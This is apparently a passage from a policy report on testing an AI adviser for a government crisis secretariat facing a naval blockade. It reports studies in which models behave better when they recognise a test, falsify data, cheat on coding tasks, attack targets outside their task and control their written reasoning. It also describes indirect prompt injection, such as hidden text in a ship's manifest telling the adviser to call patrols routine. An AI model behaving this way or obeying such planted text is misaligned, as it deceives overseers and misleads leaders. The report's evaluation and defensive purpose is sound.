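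The bias can also hide successes. If an exercise shows that a hospital's generator sits in a basement that floods, and somebody moves it, the hospital won't make the news in the next flood. Famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how well exercises predict crises and may understate how much they help. Schneider and Ganz think recent wargames about Taiwan give a warning much like Sigma's, of a costly war that would run down American weapons stocks. That war has not happened, so nobody can yet count those games as right or wrong.

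The secretariat can avoid this bias in its own exercises by choosing in January which ones to follow up and reporting on all of them in December. It could also record each weakness that officials fixed, so that the exercises don't look wasted in a year without a crisis.

### Faults in the rehearsal and faults in the people

Better testing can fix the faults in a rehearsal, but it helps much less when leaders reject a sound result or officials never act on it.

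| What went wrong | Example | Where the fault lay | What the secretariat can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy thought like the testers | Newport | Rehearsal | Have a specialist on the neighbour write its motives in several families |
| The organisers left out a hard step | Pam | Rehearsal | List everything the tests omit on the first page of the results |
| The real crisis was of another type | Cygnus | Rehearsal | Add crises that look like a blockade but need a different response |
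| The organisers overrode a bad result | Millennium Challenge | People | Report the first result, whatever follows it |
| The finding did not reach the leader | Sigma | People | Give the head of testing the right to brief leaders directly |
| Nobody carried out the repair | Pam and Cygnus | People | Give each fault an owner, a deadline and money set aside before the tests |

An AI adviser could help with the last of these. On the night before Katrina struck, the manager of the federal response centre and her colleagues searched the Pam plan and found tasks that no agency had begun. A language model could produce that list in minutes and could have done so every week for the previous year, though it could not have provided the $15,000.

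A better adviser would not have helped much with Vietnam either. Some of the officials who dismissed the Sigma games had played in them, and they would probably have raised the same objection to a machine with the same message, that somebody had built the answer into the model. Suppose that the secretariat's adviser gives the right warning in 90 per cent of the crises that need one, and leaders act on half of its warnings. Leaders then act on a correct warning in 45 per cent of those crises. Improving the adviser to 95 per cent raises that to 47.5 per cent, while persuading leaders to act on three quarters of its warnings instead raises it to 67.5 per cent. That persuasion would also make them act on more false alarms.

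## Whether the AI behaves in a real crisis as it did in rehearsal

British officials rehearsed for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. An AI adviser may also be rehearsed for the wrong crisis, and it has weaknesses that human staff mostly lack. It may recognise that it is being tested and answer differently. An enemy can plant instructions for it in a document. Its recommendation can change because a tired minister worded a question carelessly. Rehearsals can't match a real blockade exactly, but the secretariat can measure how much each of these differences changes the advice.

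### Crises that fit no family

Suppose the adviser made no severe errors in its track record, which puts the limit on its severe-error rate at 5.5 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance that the next real crisis belongs to none of the tested families. The tests provide no evidence about such a crisis, so the only limit that anyone can guarantee for it is 100 per cent. The overall limit, in per cent, is then

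0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 100 = 33.85,

or about 34 per cent. More runs of the familiar kind barely help, because even certainty that the adviser never errs in familiar crises would only lower the limit to 30 per cent.

The adviser will probably not fail in every unfamiliar crisis, but to claim a lower limit on its performance, the secretariat has to assume something about unfamiliar crises and test the assumption. The most useful step is to hold back whole scenario families, perhaps ten of the secretariat's 30, so that nobody adjusts the adviser's instructions or writes a playbook with them in mind before the final test. Holding back one run from each family would be a much weaker test, because the developers would already have seen nine other versions of the same story.

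Suppose the adviser also makes no severe errors in the 100 held-back runs. If runs within a family have a correlation of 0.5, those 100 runs provide about as much evidence as 18 independent runs, which puts the upper limit on the severe error rate at about 16.5 per cent for crises like them. The other 200 runs give a limit of about 8.25 per cent for familiar crises. The combined limit is 0.7 × 8.25 + 0.3 × 16.5, or about 11 per cent. Each separate limit has 95 per cent confidence, so the combined limit has at least 90 per cent.

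| Assumption about crises outside the tested families | Overall limit | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 per cent | |
| Half of them resemble the held-back families | 23 per cent | Ask outsiders to compare past crises with the families |
| All of them resemble the held-back families | 11 per cent | The same comparison |
| The adviser flags 80 per cent of them, and staff with a 10 per cent error rate take over | 12 per cent | Count its warnings on held-back families, and test the staff on them too |
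| The adviser does as well on them as on familiar crises | 5.5 per cent | Compare scores as scenarios become less familiar |

Outsiders should write the held-back families, though even these will cover only crises that somebody imagined.

The 30 per cent is a guess that the secretariat can improve. An official could list 40 maritime crises from the past few decades, and a colleague could decide which family, if any, each one fits. If 12 fit none, the estimate is 30 per cent, but with so few cases the true share could easily be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. At 45 per cent, the limit with no further assumptions would be 48 per cent.

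The testers can also check whether the adviser's quality scores fall as crises become less familiar. Before seeing any results, several officials rate how different each held-back family is from the nearest one already tested. A customs zone declared by a different neighbour is close, a severed gas pipeline is further away, and a cyberattack of unknown origin that stops every crane in the port is further still. If the scores hold steady across this range, the adviser's skill is probably general. If they fall with each step, leaders should expect worse advice in a crisis less familiar than any tested. With ten families, there are only three or four at each distance, so the test would detect only a large drop.

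Large developers also miss unfamiliar failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from those failures. The model was not advising ministers, but the case suggests that a secretariat with 30 scenario families will miss some failures too.

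### Saying when it is out of its depth

The table's fourth row depends on the adviser disclosing when a crisis is unfamiliar to it. OpenAI tests a simple version of this. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its flagship model, testers gave models a task that would normally need a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

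The secretariat can do the same with its satellite feed. It can also ask the adviser in every run how closely the crisis resembles ones it has handled. Comparing the answers on held-back and familiar families would help catch an adviser that calls every crisis unprecedented. The 10 per cent error rate for staff also needs checking, since an unfamiliar crisis is harder for them too.

Testers can remove the satellite feed to see how an adviser handles missing information, but they need a different test to see whether it recognises its own ignorance. They could describe a standoff over what looks like an ordinary customs zone, but in which the neighbour's government has lost control of its navy. A good adviser would notice that the warships' actions don't match the government's offers and say that its usual reasoning may not apply.

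### One sentence about being tested

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how models behave when they know they are being tested. In the experiment, 20 models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played a national leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to force another government to change a policy.

Each scenario contained five forecasts, covering the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each forecast was either "low" or "high", which makes 32 scenarios. The models rated their willingness to order the war from 0 to 100, ten times for every scenario. They then repeated the ratings with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The two rounds produced 12,800 judgements.

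The sentence cut average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3, a drop of 13.4 points. Allowing for chance and for differences between models, the drop was probably between 10.7 and 16.2 points. Every model's average fell, with the smallest drop in Gemini 3.5 Flash (5.4 points) and the largest in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (from 26.8 to almost zero).

The sentence also changed which facts most affected the answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12, although the average weight given to civilian victims hardly changed. The models mainly gave less weight to the reasons for going to war. After adjusting for the narrower range of answers under the added sentence, Chupilkin found that the effect of likely success fell by about a third and that of support at home by half. Military victims and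 economic cost also counted for less.

An open test could mislead the secretariat, which wants to learn how its adviser weighs competing concerns as well as what it recommends. Graders reading the adviser's papers from such a test might conclude that it puts sailors' lives first, when in a real blockade it might be guided mostly by whether the escort would succeed.

A leader's real decision involves far more than the experiment's five words of forecast and a number, and Chupilkin warns against reading the low scores as evidence that the models are safe for military use. The added sentence was also unusually direct, and because it named human values, a model could have taken it as an instruction to apply them. A third version that mentioned human values but not a test would have helped to show which of the two the models were responding to.

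Chupilkin says the result does not show that any model was deceiving anyone. The version without the sentence announcing the test was also plainly artificial, so the experiment compared an announced test with an unannounced one. The gap between a test and real use could be larger or smaller than the one it measured.

The secretariat could repeat this experiment on its own adviser in a day, replacing the five forecasts with the days of fuel left, the chance that an escort gets through, the ally's support, the number of sailors at risk and the cost. The 640 answers would be numbers, so nobody would have to umpire or grade them, and they would not count against the 300 runs. Adding the missing version would take another 320 answers.

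### How often models notice

Models can often recognise a test without being told, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time and the weakest about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. However, these models were asked directly, and a model may not consider the question unprompted.

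Some models, however, do mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined Astra before its release. According to Astra's system card, the model did this in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 28 per cent at the lower of those settings. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that a model can start reasoning about its graders during ordinary training to make it more capable, without anyone teaching it to.

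Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports a similar trend. Its investigators looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, they found such signs in 43 per cent of audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic did not say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models are catching up.

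Searching a model's written reasoning for the word "test" will miss many cases in which the model recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

### Which way awareness pushes the answers

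A model's awareness of being tested matters to the secretariat only if it changes the model's advice, and the evidence on that is mixed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly pursuing their own goals. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training cut covert behaviour in two models from about 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The researchers showed that awareness of testing caused part of the drop. When they suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose.

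A small test from November 2026 suggests that newer models may change their behaviour more when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. The line made almost no difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

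Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

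The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 23 per cent when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warnings as a trick. The test cases were only roughly matched to the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

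Other researchers have found little effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output mentioned being tested. All these results could be correct if the effect depends on the model and on what it infers the testers want. The secretariat therefore can't correct its scores by subtracting a standard amount. An adviser that infers it is being tested for restraint may not recommend an escort that it would recommend in a real crisis, while one that infers it is being tested for boldness may recommend an escort that it otherwise wouldn't.

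### Skill, aims and a clean record

Exercises test an AI adviser's skill better than its aims, because a misaligned adviser can pretend to have good intentions, but no adviser can fake the ability to work out how long the fuel will last.

Suppose the secretariat initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its adviser has hidden aims. If such an adviser is as skilled as a loyal one and always recognises the test, it would produce the same record. The estimate should therefore stay at 10 per cent after 300 clean runs, or even 3,000.

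Unmarked tests help when the adviser sometimes mistakes a rehearsal for reality. If it does so and gives harmful advice in one run in 20, 300 runs would contain about 15 examples. But an adviser could avoid being caught by giving harmful advice only when it is sure a crisis is real. A real blockade would be on every news channel and affect the price of shipping insurance for weeks, which testers can't imitate. The adviser would only need to be certain about one real crisis, even if it couldn't identify every test. Shadow running doesn't solve this problem, because most of its events are minor.

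This evidence does not show that current advisers have such aims, but ruling them out is difficult. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's aims in either direction, because the model often recognised the test and the testing period was only three days.

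Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, sort safety claims by how well they hold if a model behaves differently when tested. A claim that a model can do something still holds, at least for the test conditions. A claim about how often it does something becomes weaker. A claim that it misbehaves less often than some limit may be the reverse of the truth if the model can suppress the behaviour during tests. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, below a limit of 10 per cent. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 per cent.

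Some evidence about an AI's aims therefore has to come from outside the exercises. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that lets independent assessors work inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. The claims are that training gave the models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests and red teams don't bring it out, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

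A secretariat could ask its supplier which of the same four claims an outsider has checked. Another assessor, Transluce, agreed to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither assessment is about blockades, but training records might reveal a hidden loyalty long before any exercise did.

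Researchers can also change a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is close to what the secretariat needs, but customers of commercial models rarely have the access it requires, so the secretariat would have to ask the supplier to run some of the held-back scenarios this way. Hua's team also knew what difference in behaviour to look for because they had trained it into the model, and nobody would know that about a real adviser.

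A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to its motives. OpenAI told its models to control features of their reasoning, for example by using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was of medium length, Astra succeeded 61 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16 per cent. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text. But a model that can change its reasoning on instruction could also leave out an awkward motive, so a log without suspicious remarks is weaker evidence than it would have been for earlier models.

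### Comparing open tests with unmarked ones

The secretariat should run the same scenarios both labelled as exercises and unlabelled, and report the two sets of results separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over both sets can't reveal a gap between them. If half the runs look like tests and half look like ordinary work, an adviser that always behaves well in the apparent tests and never in the other runs scores 50 per cent, the same as one that behaves well half the time in both.

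Testers could run each of 30 scenarios twice, once with a note at the top saying it is an exercise and once as an ordinary request in the format officials use. Graders would see both answers without knowing which was which, and the testers would count how often the recommendation changed and in which direction. They would also have to rerun some scenarios unchanged to measure how much the recommendations vary anyway. If the note changes 12 of the 30 recommendations and ordinary variation would change four, the note probably matters.

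Making the unmarked version convincing takes more effort. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Models notice made-up data and inconsistencies in simulated tool replies. The secretariat's scenario files should therefore include the kinds of irrelevant cables and misspelt ship names found in a real inbox, and the testers should recheck the files' realism whenever the supplier updates the model.

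For Astra's system card, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one. Another model simulated the tools' replies. A judge that saw each new version beside the original picked the new one as real 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic and a far higher share in Apollo's purpose-built scenarios.

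The secretariat could replay its own requests in the same way, such as a question an official asked during last year's port strike. Replays show whether the adviser is steady in everyday work, but they contain few decisions about frigates, so they don't replace the invented crises.

Unannounced exercises test the staff as well as the AI. The head of the secretariat might warn officials that a drill will come sometime in March and then ring them at two in the morning. As usual, only the officials' pages would be marked "exercise", not the adviser's input. The best scenarios are ones the news would not have covered yet, such as secret intelligence that the neighbour will declare a customs zone on Friday. If the adviser can search the news and finds no trace of a blockade that supposedly began last week, it can tell that it is in a rehearsal.

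### Damaged and hostile inputs

Missing and contradictory reports lowered the quality of plans in WARBENCH, so the secretariat should give its adviser several versions of the same scenario: one clean, one with reports that are 12 hours old, one that contradicts itself, and one that has passed through a poor translation. Shadow running can show how flawed real reports are. If a third of the reports on a detained fishing boat arrived late, a third should arrive late in the exercise.

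Besides spreading false reports, an enemy can hide instructions to the AI inside material that it will read, which is called an indirect prompt injection. For example, a line of tiny white type in a ship's manifest might tell the adviser to describe the neighbour's patrols as routine. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which tried 15 such attacks on current models. The attacks succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time against the most vulnerable model, from Nvidia, and 2.3 per cent of the time against the most resistant, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

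Even a 2.3 per cent success rate is high when the attacker can keep trying. If attempts succeed independently at that rate, there is an even chance that at least one in 30 will work, and a government at odds with its neighbour publishes more than 30 documents a week. Better models may lower the rate. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. The secretariat's red team should still write new attacks, because a model may have learned in training to resist the known ones. For the same reason, OpenAI included some attackers that had played no part in training when it tested whether users could talk a model into giving harmful help.

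### Questions under pressure

Testers write careful questions, but a minister in a crisis may type "We have to send the frigate, how do we get it through?" The adviser then has to answer the question and also notice that it assumes the frigate should be sent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed models' decisions. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, AISI found a 24-point gap in a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, between prompts worded as questions and prompts worded in other ways. Much of what a frightened minister tells an adviser will not be worded as a question.

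A single line of instruction can matter as much as the form of the question. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, AISI tested whether Astra would attack outside targets that were not part of the task. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. An official drafting instructions during a blockade may forget a line like this that they would probably have included in a calm month.

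Testers can take the questions that officials typed at two in the morning during the no-notice drill, typing errors included, and put them to the adviser alongside polished versions of the same questions. If the hurried wording changes the recommendation in many scenarios, the secretariat can have a duty officer rewrite each leader's first question into a standard form that asks for all the options, then repeat the comparison to see whether the form works.

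## Setting how much weight leaders give the advice

After a year of testing, the secretariat knows roughly how often its AI adviser fails and in what kinds of crisis. Leaders still need to know which tasks they may use it for. A single "approved" verdict would not help them much, because an adviser that reliably summarizes forty cables may judge poorly whether a frigate should sail.

### A ladder of uses

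The secretariat can rank the possible uses of the adviser by how easily someone would catch a mistake. Uses where mistakes are harder to catch require more evidence that the adviser is reliable. Suppose 5 per cent of the adviser's papers contain a severe error. If staff catch nine in ten of those errors, one paper in 200 misleads the leaders. If they catch only half, one in 40 does.

| Use | Who would catch a mistake | Evidence needed first | Extra demand if the act can't be undone |
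|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | Anyone who opens the originals | Scores on planted facts and warning signs; a month of shadow running | An official confirms each crucial fact from a source that no AI has processed |
| Criticising a human plan | The staff who wrote it | Share of planted flaws found, and number of false objections | Staff answer each serious objection in writing |
| Proposing options | Specialists, if they have time | Graders' marks on all families, including held-back ones; sessions with officials | A lawyer and a naval officer check every option |
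| Recommending | Often nobody until it is too late | All of the above, plus severe-error counts, a comparison with staff, unmarked runs, rehearsals with leaders and outside evidence about the adviser's aims | Staff write their own recommendation before reading the adviser's |

Summarising can do harm even though it looks safe, as the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo showed. Criticising the staff's plan is probably the safest first use of the AI, because a bad objection wastes an hour of their time but leaves the plan intact.

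Leaders should list in peacetime which acts are irreversible, while nobody is arguing for one of them. Sinking a ship clearly belongs on the list. Ordering a frigate to sail is harder to classify, because leaders can recall it only until it meets the other navy.

For irreversible acts, a year of testing can't justify relying on the adviser's recommendation. The secretariat's 300 runs are worth only about 55 independent ones, far too few to show a severe-error rate below 1 per cent. Requiring the staff to agree with the adviser helps less if both tend to err in the same crises. Suppose the adviser makes severe errors in 8 per cent of crises and the staff in 10 per cent. Both go wrong in fewer than one crisis in 100 if their errors are unrelated, but in about six in 100 if four fifths of the adviser's errors occur in crises that the staff also get wrong. Agreement is therefore weak grounds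 for an irreversible act, though disagreement is still a good reason to look again.

### A validity statement for the blockade adviser

The secretariat should put the permissions and the evidence for them on one page for leaders to read before any crisis. The page might look like this, with invented results.

| Item | Blockade adviser |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The supplier's March model, with the secretariat's own instructions and search tools |
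| Permitted uses | Summarising, criticising plans and proposing options; recommending only steps that leaders can reverse |
| Scenario families | 240 ordinary runs in 30 families, ten of them held back until the final test; 60 more runs written by a red team to make the adviser fail |
| Severe errors found | Three in the ordinary runs, two of them in held-back families; nine in the red-team runs. In crises like those tested, the true rate could be as high as 8 per cent |
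| Comparison with staff | Two severe errors in 20 sessions without the adviser and one in 20 sessions with it, too few to tell apart. Graders preferred the papers written with the adviser in 16 of 20 matched pairs |
| Conditions not tested | Two hostile states acting together; a blockade longer than three weeks; whether the adviser behaves differently when it is certain that a crisis is real |
| Set it aside if | It repeats a claim that staff have disproved; rewording a question reverses its recommendation; it applies a playbook whose conditions are not met; anyone suspects tampering |
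| Expires | After six months, or on the day the supplier changes the model |

Three errors in 240 runs is a rate of 1.25 per cent. The limit, which excludes the red-team runs, is much higher because runs in the same family resemble one another.

A hurried minister will read only the row on permitted uses, so the official chairing a crisis meeting could read out the conditions in which the AI adviser has not been tested and the signs that leaders should set it aside. The official could do this before anyone opens the adviser's paper.

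### How senior officials reacted to AI evidence

The closest study of leaders receiving this kind of information is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study, which examined how analysts should present intelligence that AI has helped to produce. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, then ran a tabletop exercise on election security for 16 senior officials, using fictitious results from an invented AI system.

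The senior officials examined the AI evidence much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to determine its cause. They saw its output as a reason to investigate further, but not as enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. In a blockade, such officials would probably believe an AI adviser's report that five warships had left harbour well before they believed its explanation of why.

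Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the others out of parts of it. One person admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel confident deciding. Hughes and colleagues recommend an assessment that anyone can understand, technical detail for those who ask, and short optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings. The secretariat's page would be that assessment. However, describing a tool at length could lead decision-makers to give it more weight than other sources.

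This was one exercise with an invented system, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. It took place in January 2024, when AI was less familiar. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as they get used to AI. That could happen even if nobody has shown that the systems have become more reliable, which is a good reason to set the evidence requirements before leaders get comfortable with AI.

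### Too much trust and too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, and notes that it can persist despite contradictory information. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's good advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading under extreme stress.

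In the largest experiment on the problem, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, were told it came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

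People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident in AI.

If that is right, the basic AI briefing that Hughes and colleagues recommend for building leaders' trust could push a minister towards the peak of the curve. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers measured people's backgrounds but did not change them. Identifying an aircraft in seconds is also very different from weighing a paper for an hour. Still, a briefing on the adviser's five worst errors would probably do more good than one on how language models work.

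Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

The 45 per cent figure probably exaggerates distrust. Kahn and colleagues say their analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are about equal to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice. If the analysis included all those rounds, many of the apparent rejections were people keeping an answer that was already right. Training may not be the only reason for the cadets' advantage. They did better in practice, with 77 per cent correct against the public's 52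 per cent, and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public.

A better adviser can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when their aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the secretariat's adviser makes severe errors in 5 per cent of papers and staff catch 80 per cent of them. Then 1 per cent of papers mislead leaders. If a new version makes severe errors in only 2 per cent of papers, but staff check less carefully and catch only 30 per cent of them, 1.4 per cent of papers mislead leaders.

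### Rehearsing with leaders in the room

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the riskiest part of military AI is how people use it and come to over-rely on it. If so, even a perfect test of the adviser alone would miss much of the danger. The experts at the Carnegie workshop wanted to know a system before trusting it. Rehearsing with the adviser lets leaders get to know it and lets testers see how leaders use it.

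An adviser that writes excellent papers is not yet much use to the country if those papers change no bad decisions. The secretariat can test for this by borrowing the design of the aircraft experiment. Each minister reads a short case, writes down a choice, then reads the adviser's paper and chooses again. The testers count how often ministers switched from a bad choice to a good one, and how often they did the reverse.

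Suppose eight ministers each work through five half-hour cases, and the testers plant a severe error in the papers for two of each minister's cases. That gives 16 chances to follow bad advice. If ministers follow it four times, the rate is 25 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from 7 to 52 per cent. The main benefit is that each minister learns which kind of mistake they tend to miss.

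Planted errors may lead ministers to think that the adviser is wrong two times in five, so the testers must reveal them afterwards and give the real error rate. Ministers who expect a trap will also read more carefully than usual. Spreading the cases, clearly marked as practice, among ordinary papers over several months would reduce this effect.

Some problems appear only when the group meets. In the CETaS exercise, a few confident people dominated the discussion. In a cabinet, ministers may stop objecting once the prime minister agrees with the adviser. Testers could check for this by having the prime minister speak first in one case and last in a similar one.

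Leaders should also practise working without the adviser. Halfway through one exercise, the umpire could announce that someone has tampered with the adviser and that the staff must finish alone. If they can't, the secretariat has delegated so much planning that it has lost some of its own understanding. The validity statement should also list which current leaders have rehearsed with the adviser, because ministers change after elections and a new foreign minister will have the test results without having practised with it.

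### Who should run the tests and see the failures

The secretariat knows the job best and can use secret reports in its scenarios, but it has spent a year and a good deal of money on the adviser, and its head may not want to tell ministers that the project failed. The supplier can inspect the model's training and internals, which nobody else can do easily, but it wants to sell the system and could tune later versions to any scenarios it sees. An outside body has less reason to bias the result, though it may lack security clearances or experience of blockades.

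The US government is already arguing about which agencies should test AI. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that an executive order of June 2026 gave the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, the power to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluation. One candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. Horizon also mentions the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have scientists and classified facilities. These bodies mostly test whether a model is dangerous or secure. Judging its advice about a foreign navy takes diplomats and naval officers, whom none of these bodies would normally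 employ for testing.

Hughes and colleagues propose that a formal accreditation programme check that AI systems meet minimum standards, such as robustness and security, while each organisation tests a system on its own problems and has its testing process accredited too. For the blockade adviser, the secretariat could run the exercises, and a national audit office with cleared staff could write the held-back scenario families, choose the graders and sign the validity statement. The supplier would provide training records and access to the model but would not see the scenarios.

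The same division helps decide who may see the failures. Leaders and the legislature's security committee need all of them. To fix each fault, the supplier needs a description of it, such as "confuses customs boardings with attacks", but not the scenario that revealed it. Other offices that use the same model should receive the descriptions too, because their copies probably have the same faults. The neighbour must not get them, because they would show it how to make the adviser fail.

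Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, so someone outside the secretariat should decide what stays secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the voluntary US framework for testing new models, finalised by early August 2026, was still confidential in September. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. The secretariat could publish the numbers of runs and severe errors without revealing any scenario.

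### What governments require before use

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires US national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also set up "rigorous" testing and evaluation, and prevent companies from materially modifying any system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for how their people use AI.

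The memorandum does not set a pass mark, a minimum number of tests or a requirement to compare an AI adviser with human staff. It left much of the detail for later, giving officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems and 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for review. The public may never see those methods, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". It also proposes a test range for national security AI, if money is available.

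The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", so an agency that calls an adviser reliable should be able to name those conditions, as a validity statement would. But the memorandum also tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption, and notes that it replaced the Biden administration's policy.

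In April 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported that Britain had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for AI across government. The Ministry of Defence has required since 2022 that its AI systems be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, but its rules don't cover a civilian office advising ministers. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, come closest to a validity statement. They call for AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives, but leave others to choose the tests and the passing score.

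### Delay, false assurance and the untested alternative

The armed forces will first complain that testing delays useful tools while rivals move faster. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) wants American defenders to get the best models quickly, but he also wants rigorous testing, because planning software fails without anyone noticing until the crisis it was meant to resolve. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and acknowledges his commercial interest.

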